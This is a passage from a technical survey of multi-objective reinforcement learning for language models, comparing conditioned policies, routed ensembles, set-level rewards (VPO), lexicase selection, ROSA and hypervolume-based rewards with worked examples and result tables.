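The main advantage of a conditioned policy is that it requires training only one model. If a designer rounds the weights to tenths and trains a model for each combination, two components require 11 models, three require 66 and five require 1,001. These counts are somewhat higher than necessary, because with weighted sums one policy is enough for each supported solution. Minecart needs seven policies, and the four-answer example needs three. For a language model, though, the frontier differs from prompt to prompt, so even a small change in the weights may change the best answer to some prompts.

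| Approach for language models | Models to train | How the weighting takes effect | Extra work per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate training for each weighting | One per weighting | The user picks a model | None |
| Rewarded soups | One per component | Averages the specialists' parameters | Mixing parameters |
| *Conditional Language Policy* | One set of parameters per component, partly shared | Mixes parameters that trained together | Mixing parameters |
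| Prompt conditioning with online DPO | One | Goes into the prompt | None |

A conditioned policy can also respond to weightings absent from training. Its output tends to change smoothly with the weighting, whereas the best answer under a weighted sum can change abruptly. Errors near such a change lose little reward. If the policy still writes D when the weight on the first component is 0.72, it loses 0.02 compared with A, but if it writes D when the weight is 1, it loses 0.30. A tendency to compromise therefore does the most damage at the corners, where one component has all the weight, so they are a good place to check a conditioned policy.

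Sharing parameters can help or hurt. It helps when the best policies have skills in common, such as driving the cart or writing grammatical summaries, because the network learns these once. In Minecart with rare changes and diverse memory, the conditioned network and the separate networks ended with almost the same regret, but the conditioned network reached that level sooner. With continuous changes, no separate network had time to learn a policy for its weighting, and the algorithm often kept old networks with inflated estimates instead of better new ones.

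*Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) also reports a favourable result. Its algorithm builds a collection of robot controllers that differ in both behaviour and trade-offs, and improves them with policy gradients. An earlier version trained a separate policy and critic for each reward component. The new version uses a single policy and critic, both conditioned on the weighting. This reduced the computation needed for training, and the new version matched or beat the earlier one on all six robot tasks, with smoother trade-offs. But the earlier version could push controllers only towards the extremes of the trade-off, so part of the gain may come from training on intermediate weightings rather than from sharing a network.

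Chen and colleagues take sharing further by training on reward functions that no weighting of the components can express. Their policy receives a learned code for a reward function instead of the weighting. During training, the algorithm computes the code from small random batches of past experience, so the same weighting gives a slightly different code each time. The policy therefore practises a wider range of behaviour than users will request. The method outperformed earlier conditioned methods on a range of benchmark tasks and did particularly well when training used only a few weightings. Codes drawn at random, without reference to the actual rewards, worked poorly, so the extra tasks had to be relevant.

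The drawback of sharing is lower quality at a given weighting. The DPO specialists beat the conditioned model on their own components, and the agents trained on a fixed reward had higher returns in two of the three games above. Quality can also fall as the number of solutions grows. In the nutrient tree, both versions of the conditioned network were close to optimal with 32 leaves but noticeably worse with 128, after the same number of training episodes. The network may have lacked capacity or had too little practice on each leaf. A designer who cares most about a few known weightings should therefore compare the conditioned policy with a specialist at each of them.

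### A few policies with routing

A designer can also train a handful of policies and pick among them, which is a middle option between one shared policy and one policy per weighting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) starts with a few randomly initialised policies. At each iteration, the algorithm draws a weighting and collects episodes, choosing a policy at random for each one. It then estimates how well every policy would score in the states that each episode visited, assigns the episode to the policy with the highest weighted score, and updates that policy only on its assigned episodes. As a result, the policies specialise in different regions of weightings.

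When a user supplies a weighting, the system runs the policy whose average returns have the highest weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues prove that no random mixture of the policies can do better, because a mixture's weighted return is an average of the individual policies' weighted returns.

The method had the largest hypervolume on three simulated robots. The table compares it with Q-Pensieve, which trains a single conditioned policy, and with two other ways of dividing the work among several policies. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

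| Robot | Single conditioned policy | Random assignment | Learned gate | Routing by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 4.85 | 3.17 | 4.40 | 5.17 |
| Hopper | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| Ant | 1.83 | 1.81 | 1.60 | 2.03 |

Random assignment did worse than the single conditioned policy on all three robots, so having several policies was not enough by itself. Routing clearly beat the conditioned policy on the half-cheetah, but the reported variation overlaps on the hopper and the ant. Adding a policy leaves fewer episodes for the others, and it did not always help. Among ensembles of two to five policies, three worked best on the half-cheetah and the hopper, and five on the ant.

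Zhang and colleagues also compared routing with the envelope update on two grid tasks. Routing found 10 solutions on the first task and 64 on the second, while the envelope update found 1 and 30. These gaps are hard to interpret because Yang and colleagues had found nearly every solution with the envelope update on their own version of the first task, a treasure hunt. Differences in the task or the tuning may explain much of the result.

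The gains were modest with small language models. Each policy was a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared model. Compared with a single policy, routing raised hypervolume from 0.51 to 0.54 and from 0.46 to 0.48 on two datasets with Qwen3-1.7B, and from 0.34 to 0.35 and from 0.52 to 0.55 with Llama-3.2-1B.

Routing should help most when different weightings require different behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a conflict coefficient, which compares how often each policy takes each action in each state with the average over all the policies. It is zero when the policies behave identically and at most K − 1 for K policies. In their theory, the total regret during learning grows with the square root of one plus the coefficient, so completely separate policies have about √K times as much regret as identical ones. They tested this by moving two goals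 apart in a simple environment. With the goals in the same place, the coefficient was 0 and routing did not reduce regret. At separations of 2 and 8, the coefficient was 0.74 and 1.00, and routing reduced regret by 5.8 and 36.0.

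## Training one response to contain a set of answers

A model can learn specialised answers without seeing the weighting if it writes several answers at once and the reward depends on all of them. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), the method that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose, trains a language model to write m answers, one after another, in a single response. The scorer gives each answer its own reward vector. The algorithm then draws many weightings and, under each one, counts only the score of the best answer in the response. The average of these best scores is the set-level reward, which the whole response receives:

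R(S) = average over w of [ max over y in S of w · r(y) ]

Here S is the set of answers in the response, r(y) is the reward vector of answer y, and w comes from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. (The formula is a version of the R2 indicator, an older measure of how well a set of solutions serves a range of preferences.)

The algorithm has to take the maximum over the answers in a set before it averages over the weightings. If it averaged first, three copies of D would be as good as any other set. When it takes the maximum first, an answer adds to the reward under every weighting where it beats the rest of its set.

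| Answers in the response | Set-level reward | Best score at equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C and D | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| B and C | 0.713 | 0.55 |
| A and D, or B and D | 0.745 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B, C and D | 0.755 | 0.70 |
| A, B and D | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| All four | 0.79 | 0.70 |

D alone scores 0.70. A scores higher than D when the weight on the first component is above 0.7, which happens in 30% of draws, and its average lead in those draws is 0.15. Adding A therefore raises the score by 0.045, to 0.745. B adds the same amount when the weight on the second component is above 0.7, so A, B and D together score 0.79. A and B alone score 0.75, the average of the larger of the two weights.

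C adds nothing to a set that already contains A, B and D. The best pair leaves out D, and the last column shows that this is a problem if the target is equal weights. Allowing a third answer solves the problem here. Drawing weightings closer to the target also solves it. If both Dirichlet parameters are 2 instead of 1, A and D score 0.723, while A and B score only 0.688.

### The algorithm

VPO changes how the reward is computed, so it can work with any policy-gradient method. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use GRPO, with n = 8 responses per prompt, m = 3 answers per response and K = 100 weightings. For each prompt, the algorithm takes these steps:

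1. Sample n responses from the current model, each containing m answers.
2. Separate the answers and score each one on every component.
3. Draw K weightings from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, to be shared by all n responses.
4. For each response and each weighting, find the highest weighted sum among the m answers.
5. Average these K values to get the response's estimated reward, R̂(S) = (1/K) Σₖ max over y in S of w⁽ᵏ⁾ · r(y).
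6. Compute the advantage, (R̂(S) − group mean) / group standard deviation.
7. Apply that one number to every token of the response and make the usual GRPO update.

Suppose a group contains four responses with three answers each:

| Answers in the response | Set-level reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D, D, D | 0.700 | −1.03 |
| C, D, D | 0.710 | −0.74 |
| A, D, D | 0.745 | +0.25 |
| A, B, D | 0.790 | +1.53 |

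Training reinforces the two responses that contain A. The effect is clearest when the model has almost collapsed to D. If seven of eight responses contain only D and the eighth has A in place of one D, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. In ordinary GRPO with equal weights, a single A among seven copies of D gets −2.65. So VPO makes a rare specialist more likely, while GRPO makes it less likely, as long as the model still produces it occasionally.

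Sharing the draws matters even with 100 weightings, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses contain just A and B. With shared draws, their rewards are identical, and the implementation sets every advantage to zero. With separate draws, their rewards would vary by about 0.014 by chance, and the division would scale these differences up to advantages of normal size.

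### What the best set contains

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove a proposition about the sets that maximise R for a single prompt. They assume a finite list of possible answers and treat answers with the same reward vector as one. Let s be the number of supported answers.

- If m is at least s, every optimal set contains all the supported answers. It therefore has a best answer for every weighting, including the target.
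- If m is less than s, every optimal set consists of m distinct answers, and a larger m would allow a strictly higher reward. At least one optimal set contains only supported answers.

The proof of the first part uses an upper bound on R. Under a given weighting, no set can score more than the best of all possible answers, so R is at most the average of that best score over the weightings (0.79 in the example). A set with every supported answer reaches this bound, because under any weighting at least one supported answer is among the best. This holds even when answers tie. Arbitrarily close to a tie there are weightings with a single best answer, which is supported by definition, and since the list of answers is finite, one of these must also be among the best at the tie. A set that lacks a supported answer scores below the best possible answer throughout the missing answer's cell. The cell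 has positive probability, so the set's average is below the bound.

When a set has fewer slots than there are supported answers, replacing an empty or duplicate slot with a missing supported answer always raises the reward, so an optimal set has no empty or duplicate slots. Adding a slot also raises the highest achievable reward, because the new slot can hold another missing answer.

The last claim follows from the earlier result that some mixture of supported answers does at least as well as any unsupported answer on every component. If we replace the unsupported answer with one drawn at random from that mixture, the set's expected reward does not fall, because the average of a maximum is at least as high as the maximum of the averages. So at least one of the replacements must be at least as good as the original. For example, a mixture of A and D dominates C. In the set of B and C, replacing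 C with A raises the reward from 0.713 to 0.75, and replacing it with D raises the reward to 0.745.

When a response contains only one answer (m = 1), VPO has the same optimum as training with equal weights, as did training with the hidden random weightings in the previous section. When the reward has only one component, R is the score of the best of the m answers, so one good answer is enough to maximize it.

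### Limits of the proposition

The proposition describes the best sets but doesn't guarantee that training finds them. A model that never writes A cannot learn to include it, and a small model may be unable to write all the supported answers even if they appear during training. The proof also assumes that preferences are weighted sums of the rewards, so an optimal set never has to include C, even though a user with a non-linear preference might want it.

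The first part is more useful, but it applies only if there are enough slots. Designers rarely know how many supported answers a prompt has, and three slots could easily be too few for a task with five reward components, let alone 32 tests. The second part still guarantees m distinct answers, but the target's best answer may not be among them, as the pair of A and B shows.

On many coding problems, the proposition gives no reason for a response to contain varied answers. If a correct program is among the possible answers, it scores 1 under every weighting and is the only supported answer, so a response that contains it gets the full reward whatever else it contains. In practice, the incentive for variety comes from problems where each of the model's current programs fails some tests, and it should fade on problems that the model learns to solve completely.

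The objective also does not reward differences between responses. A policy that writes the same optimal set every time is optimal, so ten responses of three answers each could repeat the same three answers. In the MuSiQue evaluation, a pool of thirty candidates from VPO had 3.33 distinct reward vectors on average. Repeated sets could explain this low number, but the untrained model's pool had only 4.04, so the model may have been able to reach only a few distinct vectors. A designer who needs more variety may therefore have to increase m instead of sampling more responses.

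### Lexicase selection

Researchers in genetic programming had already found that varying how much each test counts helps preserve specialists. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, repeatedly selects some as parents, and alters or combines them to make new ones. Selecting by average score tends to eliminate a program that solves one difficult test but fails most others, even though that program may contain a useful part of the solution.

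Lexicase selection avoids the average. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, recommend it for problems whose solutions must perform optimally on every one of many tests. It selects each parent as follows:

1. Put the tests in a random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the best result on the first test.
3. Among those, keep only the programs with the best result on the next test, and continue until one program is left.
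4. If several programs survive all the tests, pick one of them at random.

This selects A from the four answers if the first component comes first, and B otherwise. It never selects D. This follows from a theorem in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017), which states that lexicase selection picks only Pareto-optimal programs that are best, or tied for best, on at least one test.

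La Cava and colleagues use an example with five programs and four tests to show how lexicase selection differs from selection by average error. One program has an average error of 2.75, which is worse than three of the others, but it alone has the lowest error on the third test. Lexicase selection picks it 33% of the time. Tournament selection, which here draws two programs at random and keeps the one with the lower average error, picks it 12% of the time. Another program shares the lowest average error, 2.5, but doesn't have the lowest error on any test by itself. Tournament selection picks it 28% of the time, and lexicase selection never does.

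*DALex* (Ni, Ding and Spector, 2024) uses random weights to approximate lexicase selection. It draws an importance score for each test from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of these scores, and selects the program with the lowest weighted error. As the standard deviation grows, each weight becomes much larger than the next largest, and the method approaches lexicase selection. In the four-answer example, D would win 45% of selections at a standard deviation of 1 and about 2% at 20, a value that Ni and colleagues use to imitate lexicase selection. *DALex* is also faster than lexicase selection because a computer can do many selections in one matrix multiplication.

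Strict lexicase selection works poorly with graded scores. Exact ties are rare, so the first test usually decides the outcome by itself. Relaxed versions also keep programs that score close to the best, and smaller standard deviations in DALex have a similar effect.

In *Particularity* (2023), Spector, Ding and Boldi argue that lexicase selection works because its varied populations reflect the variety of the tests, not because variety is valuable in itself. They leave open how far the benefits extend to methods without a population. (Boldi is also the first author of the VPO paper, as Bahlous-Boldi.) VPO trains only one model, but each response resembles a very small population in which an answer is worth including if it scores highest under some weightings. D is useful in VPO, unlike in lexicase selection, because uniform draws often give the two components similar weights.

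### Several answers with a fixed reward

The practice of writing several answers in one response comes from *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for questions that have several right answers or give too little information to settle on one, such as a diagnosis from a short description of symptoms. The model reasons about the candidates together and then lists K distinct answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list. When only one answer can be correct, the reward is 1 if the list contains it and 0 otherwise, so training directly optimizes pass@K. In a second version, the model also states its confidence in each answer and loses reward for confidence that does not match the result.

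Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list three answers and compared it with three independent samples from a model trained in the ordinary way. On short Python exercises, an average of 1.35 of the three listed programs were correct, compared with 0.98 of the three independent samples, and the list took 235 tokens instead of 512. On medical diagnosis, the list took 677 tokens instead of 1,191, mainly because the model did not repeat its reasoning for each answer. But its first diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

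In this format, the model writes each answer with the earlier ones in context, so it can avoid repeating them. If it drew three answers independently, with A, B and D equally likely, it would produce all three only 22% of the time.

The format alone does not reward specialised answers. Specialisation also requires scoring each set by its best answer and varying the weights. As a baseline, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues adapted the method to graded rewards by adding up the target-weighted scores of the distinct answers. With equal weights, the best pair is C and D, the answers with the highest individual scores, which total 1.25. Random weightings would not change this, because the expected sum depends only on the average weighting. Replacing the sum with a maximum while keeping the weights equal would not help either, because every set that contains D would score 0.70.

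### Prompts, parsing and duplicates

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues adapt each task's usual prompt to request three different answers in numbered tags. For the maze, they ask for three "genuinely different" routes and show an example of the format. For the EUREQA puzzles, they ask for different candidate names instead of paraphrases. The prompts contain no weightings and don't assign each answer a component, so the model has to learn from the reward which trade-offs to cover.

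A model may need training just to answer well in this format. On the mazes, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model had a best@3 of 0.341 with the ordinary prompt and 0.066 with the multi-answer prompt, but on MuSiQue it did better with the multi-answer prompt (0.402 against 0.310). A quick check like this is worthwhile before training, because a response with no readable answers gets a reward of zero, and a group made up of such responses provides no training signal.

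A response that contains several answers may also need a higher length limit. The researchers doubled the limit for the maze, MuSiQue and tool-use tasks. In the coding experiments they kept it at 4,096 tokens, so three programs had to fit in the space that GRPO had for one.

The parser reads only the first m numbered answers, so the model gains nothing by writing more. A missing or unreadable answer gets a reward vector of zeros. Since the set-level reward is a maximum, the model can try an unusual answer in one slot without losing the reward from a good answer in another. Giving zeros to missing answers is safe only if scores are never negative. If a component were a penalty that ran from −1 to 0, an empty slot could score higher than a real attempt, and the model might learn to leave slots blank. Shifting the penalty to run from 0 to 1 would prevent this.

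Puri and colleagues give the whole response no reward if any two answers match after normalisation. VPO doesn't need this rule because a duplicate only wastes a slot. Its implementation does replace duplicates with zeros during training, but this affects only the baseline that adds up the scores.

The two methods also differ in what they count as a repeat. In one of the Python examples from Puri and colleagues, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in that one stores the text in variables first. Puri and colleagues' method still counts these two as different answers because their code differs. VPO would treat all three programs as equivalent because they pass the same tests. That suits a search for higher scores, but not a user who wants to compare different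 ways of writing correct code.

The order of the answers does not affect the set-level reward, so an application that shows users only the first answer could present A when D would have been better. The application should instead score the answers under the target weighting and choose among them.

### One reward for every answer

In the group of four responses above, every token of the response with A, D and D gets an advantage of +0.25, so the redundant second D is reinforced as much as the useful A. In the response with three copies of D, each copy gets −1.03, even though D belongs in the best set. Such errors should partly cancel over many groups, because responses with a useful answer in place of a duplicate score higher on average. But the errors add noise, which probably gets worse as m grows and each answer accounts for less of the total.

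Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest a possible extension that credits each answer separately, for example according to the weightings it wins. In a response with A, B and D, the answers would win 30%, 30% and 40% of draws, respectively. A second copy of D would win no more weightings and could get no credit.

Dividing credit among answers is hard when one response contains them all, because the reasoning at the start may contribute to every answer, and each answer changes what the model writes next. If writing A first makes the model more likely to continue with B, A should get some of the credit for B's contribution. A shared reward includes these effects, but separate credit for each answer could miss them. This problem doesn't arise when the answers come from separate responses. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues,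 2026) also averages the best score over random rewards, but it samples the answers independently and credits each one for its own contribution.

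## Training on independent samples with credit for each

GX-Chen and colleagues call their method Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). For each prompt, the model writes n separate responses, none of which can depend on the others. The designer supplies a probability distribution ρ over reward functions, and training maximises

average over R drawn from ρ, and over n independent responses, of [ max over i of R(yᵢ) ]

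If ROSA's reward functions are uniformly drawn weightings of one reward vector, it gives a given set the same score as Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), but ROSA also allows reward functions that are not weighted sums. GX-Chen and colleagues intend it for prompts that don't fully specify what the user wants, questions with several right answers, and reward models that may be wrong. In each case nobody knows exactly which reward applies, so committing to one answer is risky.

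### Credit for raising the maximum

The gradient estimate is

Σᵢ cᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ), where cᵢ = average over R of [ max over all j of R(yⱼ) − max over j ≠ i of R(yⱼ) ]

The credit cᵢ for a sample yᵢ is the best score among all the samples minus the best score among the others. The second term does not depend on yᵢ, so subtracting it reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average.

Suppose a policy writes each of the four answers in the running example with probability 0.25. It samples A, C and D, and the algorithm draws two weightings.

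| Weighting | Score of A | Score of C | Score of D | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | A gets 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | D gets 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 |

A and D each get an average credit of 0.075 over the two weightings, and C gets none. If the policy is a softmax with one adjustable parameter per answer, a step of size 1 raises A and D to 25.9% and lowers B and C to 24.1%. Credits are never negative, so an unhelpful answer becomes less likely only because others become more likely.

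If the samples are A, D and D, then A gets 0.045 averaged over all weightings, and each D gets nothing because removing one D leaves the other. VPO would instead give all three answers the same advantage.

### The mix of answers at the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues prove their main results under a strong assumption: each reward function gives 1 to a single correct action and 0 to all others, and no two reward functions share a correct action. If reward function i has probability αᵢ and the policy picks its correct action with probability pᵢ, the objective is

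Σᵢ αᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

When n = 1, this is an ordinary expected reward, and it is optimal to always pick the most probable reward function's action. When n ≥ 2, raising an action's probability has diminishing returns, because a more probable action is more likely to be in the set already. If the m reward functions are equally probable, the unique optimum is then to give each correct action probability 1/m, as with the image modes described earlier.

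For unequal probabilities, the optimum is

pᵢ = 1 − (k − 1) αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

where the sum runs over the k most probable reward functions, and k is as large as possible while the least probable of them still gets a positive pᵢ. The other actions get zero.

| Samples per prompt | Optimum for probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | Optimum for probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
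| 2 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.67, 0.33 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24 |

The number of samples therefore affects the mix as much as the probabilities do. With two samples, the policy drops the rarest of three preferences. With many samples, the mix barely depends on the probabilities. The policy's mix matches the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 exactly only because there are two reward functions and n = 2.

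The assumption fails in the four-answer example, where D gets partial credit under every weighting. With uniformly drawn weightings, the best policy writes D 73% of the time at n = 2, 39% at n = 4 and 33% at n = 8, and splits the rest equally between A and B. It never writes C, for the same reason that C is never needed in VPO. So even with a symmetric distribution of rewards, n changes the best policy once answers can partly substitute for one another.

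A more common way to get variety is to add a bonus to a fixed reward. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, puts some probability on every action, however bad. Another kind of bonus multiplies each sample's reward by the share of other samples that differ from it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this can rank policies in the wrong order. If only one answer is correct, four correct samples score 0 because they are identical, while two correct and two wrong samples score 1.33. Under ROSA, moving probability from wrong answers to a correct one always raises a policy's score.

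### How many samples to draw

With equally probable reward functions, every n from 2 upwards has the same optimum, but some values reach it faster. GX-Chen and colleagues measure how sharply the objective curves at the optimum. For each action the curvature is

n(n − 1)(1 − 1/m)^(n−2) / m

(They leave out the final division by m, which does not affect the comparison between values of n.) For two reward functions, this gives 1 at n = 2, 1.5 at n = 4, 0.44 at n = 8 and 0.007 at n = 16. The peak is near n = 2m, and they suggest keeping n below that.

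A large n slows learning because samples rarely earn credit. For example, a policy might write one of two correct answers 70% of the time and the other 30%. With four samples, a sample of the rarer answer earns credit if the other three are all the common answer, which happens 34% of the time. With sixteen samples, it earns credit only 0.5% of the time, because another copy of the rarer answer is almost always present. The policy hardly moves from 70/30, although the optimum is 50/50. Accuracy suffers in the same way. A policy that writes each correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time already reaches 99.7% of the maximum with sixteen samples, so removing the wrong answers would gain little.

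If n is very small, training may barely raise the probability of rare answers. Onoda and colleagues tested this with their multi-axis max@K, which averages the best score over a fixed list of modes. They used nine modes, the rarest of which started at a probability of 0.002. After training, that mode had reached 0.004 with n = 3, 0.094 with n = 8 and 0.110 with n = 9. The optimum is one ninth (about 0.111) for all three values of n. They recommend setting n equal to the number of modes, which falls inside the range that GX-Chen and colleagues suggest.

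GX-Chen and colleagues also replace the maximum with a softmax average, which weights each sample's score by its exponential. With eight samples and pass/fail rewards, the average is 0.28 for one correct sample, 0.48 for two and 1 for eight. A second copy of a correct answer therefore still raises the average, and the learning signal fades more slowly than with the maximum. They prove that any function of the number of correct samples has the same even optimum if each additional correct sample raises it, but by less than the one before.

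### Experiments with opposed and uncertain rewards

In the simplest test, a small transformer reads three integers and writes five more. The first of two rewards is +1 if all five have the same parity as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if they are mixed. The second reward is the negative of the first, so their average is zero for every response. Ordinary policy-gradient training therefore had no reward signal and made no progress, even with a diversity bonus.

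A set with one response of each parity scores 1 under both rewards, while a set with only one parity averages 0 across the two. ROSA's model learned to write responses of both parities. A single sample satisfied a given reward about half the time, and further samples supplied the other parity. This shows that the mechanism works, although few practical rewards are exact opposites.

The second test trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. Each of four equally probable reward functions gave 1 for a correct solution in its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The algorithm drew eight samples per problem. The average of these rewards is the same for every correct solution within the ranges, and the ordinary model wrote mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters.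 ROSA's model covered all four ranges and matched the ordinary model's overall pass@k.

Variety in length is not always useful. For one simple exercise with complex numbers, ROSA's model wrote one solution of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one repeats the same two-line calculation several times and adds remarks about the uses of complex numbers. The reward functions checked only correctness and length, so the padded solution earned full reward.

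A third experiment trained a policy on six reward functions that agree on the best action in some situations and differ in others. Their probabilities were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the group size was eight. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on the most heavily weighted rewards, and with a large bonus it also spread probability over bad actions. ROSA covered all six rewards roughly in proportion to their weights, as the formula predicts for situations where each reward has a different best action. The predicted shares are about 25% for the reward with probability 0.3, 20% for each with probability 0.2, and 12% for each with probability 0.1.

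The fourth experiment tested training with unreliable scoring. Each MATH problem had a panel of eight judges, and each judge gave 1 to any response that matched its own target answer. Depending on the noise level, only six, three or one of the judges had the right target, and the learner had no information about which ones. GX-Chen and colleagues compared ROSA with training on the judges' average reward and with two cautious alternatives, which used the panel's lowest reward or the average minus the standard deviation. ROSA performed better than all three alternatives across the three noise levels.

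The theory explains this result most easily when only one of the eight judges is right. If the other seven all have different targets, eight answers tie for the highest average reward, and a policy that commits to one of them will usually be wrong. ROSA's optimal policy still produces all eight, so repeated sampling can find the right answer. With three correct judges, the average reward favours the right answer unless several wrong judges agree, so ROSA's advantage there probably comes from the training process rather than a better optimum.

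GX-Chen and colleagues then took the models they had trained with noisy judges and tested them, without further training, on AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. The ROSA models had higher pass@k. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the benchmark has only 30 problems, and the researchers plot the results without stating the size of the gain.

### Credit for each mode in image generation

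Multi-axis max@K applies the same credit rule to a fixed list of modes. Within a set of images, the best image for each mode earns its margin over the runner-up. An image's total credit is the weighted sum of these margins over modes, so an image that is second best on every mode earns nothing. Onoda and colleagues reduce the noise by generating more images than the set size. In their main experiment, they generate 16 images per prompt for sets of five. They compare each image with every group of four others and average its improvement over the best image in each group.

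Their largest experiment addressed the tendency of image generators to show most members of an occupation with a similar appearance. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts for neutral portraits, with one mode for each of five perceived racial categories, and generated 16 images for each of 200 occupations. Their Fairness Score is 1 if the five categories have equal shares across all the images and 0 if every image falls into one category. Of the three evaluators in the table, only the first also supplied the training reward.

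| Training | CLIP, used in training | Vision-language model | FairFace classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 |
| GRPO, each image scored alone | 0.450 | 0.285 | 0.521 |
| Reward for belonging to a less frequent category | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 |
| Multi-axis max@K | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

Image quality and the match to the prompt did not fall. The gain in balance was smaller within individual prompts than across them. The trained model showed all five categories in 19% of its 16-image batches, up from 9%, but a generator that produced each category with equal probability would do so in 86%. Much of the overall balance therefore comes from different occupations favoring different categories. Onoda and colleagues warn that the method can only shift probability among modes that the generator already produces.

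Unequal mode weights have the effect that ROSA's formula predicts. With a weight of 8 on one of nine modes and 1 on the rest, the formula gives that mode 66% of the probability for sets of three but only 16% for sets of 32. In the researchers' synthetic test, the favoured mode's share was likewise large for small sets and fell towards one ninth as the sets grew.

### Independent samples or one response

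Independent samples make credit easier to assign, since each response has its own reasoning and its own reward. They can also be generated in parallel and work with an ordinary prompt. VPO needs a model that can follow a multi-answer format, and its responses get longer as it lists more answers. But VPO's answers can share one stretch of reasoning instead of each starting from scratch, as independent samples do.

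Independent samples cannot be coordinated, so they sometimes repeat an answer. In the four-answer example, a response that always contains A, B and D has a set-level reward of 0.79, while the best possible policy for three independent samples averages 0.741. Larger pools narrow the gap. If A, B and D are equally likely, ten samples include all three 95% of the time.

Language models may not use the chance to react to earlier answers. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with chains in which the model saw its previous solutions and tried again. Independent sampling did better on AIME 2025 and on competitive programming. The gap remained when both methods chose the final answer in the same way. The longer prompt did not explain the gap either, since adding 32,000 tokens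 of unrelated code left the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 63%.

The chains explored less than independent samples did. By one text-embedding measure, the average similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions to the programming problems was 0.877 for independent samples and 0.966 for chains that included every earlier solution. In one mathematics chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly identical reasoning, when the correct answer was 735. Models also used far fewer reasoning tokens once they were given a previous solution.

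These models were not trained on a set-level reward, so the results show their default behavior. VPO's results suggest that training can change this behavior. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' baseline, trained on best@4 with the weights fixed at the target, uses independent samples.

| Task | Independent, best@3 | VPO, best@3 | Independent, best@30 | VPO, best@30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
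| MuSiQue | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.940 | 0.897 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

With three candidates, the independent method scored higher than VPO on three of the four tasks, but with thirty, VPO did better on most tasks. The methods differ in both their weightings and how they produce answers, so the table doesn't show how much each difference matters. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also trained independent samples on random weightings, but they scored each sample alone. A direct test would combine independent samples and random weightings with VPO's set-level reward, and neither they nor GX-Chen and colleagues report one. Without that test, independent samples are the simpler choice for a model that handles lists badly or a task with long answers. VPO is more attractive when the pool is small and the answers need to complement one another.

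### Rewards for added hypervolume

A third design lets each answer see the earlier ones but still rewards it separately. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, use it to design digital circuits, which trade off power, delay and area. The prompt contains the specification, the circuits so far and their measurements. The model writes one more circuit, and its reward is 0 if the circuit fails its tests and otherwise

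1 + (hypervolume with the new circuit − hypervolume without it)

with the added hypervolume capped at 3. The three scores compare the new circuit with a reference design, so a circuit that matches the reference scores 1 on each.

Like hypervolume scalarisation, this reward can favour an unsupported answer such as C. It also depends on the order of the samples. In the four-answer example, with a reference point of (0, 0), C earns 0.03 if it comes after D, but if C comes first it earns 0.24 and D then earns 0.28. ROSA compares the whole group with and without each sample, so order does not matter. However, two identical samples both earn nothing under ROSA, whereas the order-dependent reward gives the first copy full credit. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar with-and-without comparison to proposals that a checker accepts or rejects. If coverage is measured suitably,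 each accepted proposal's credit is proportional to the hypervolume that only it contributes.

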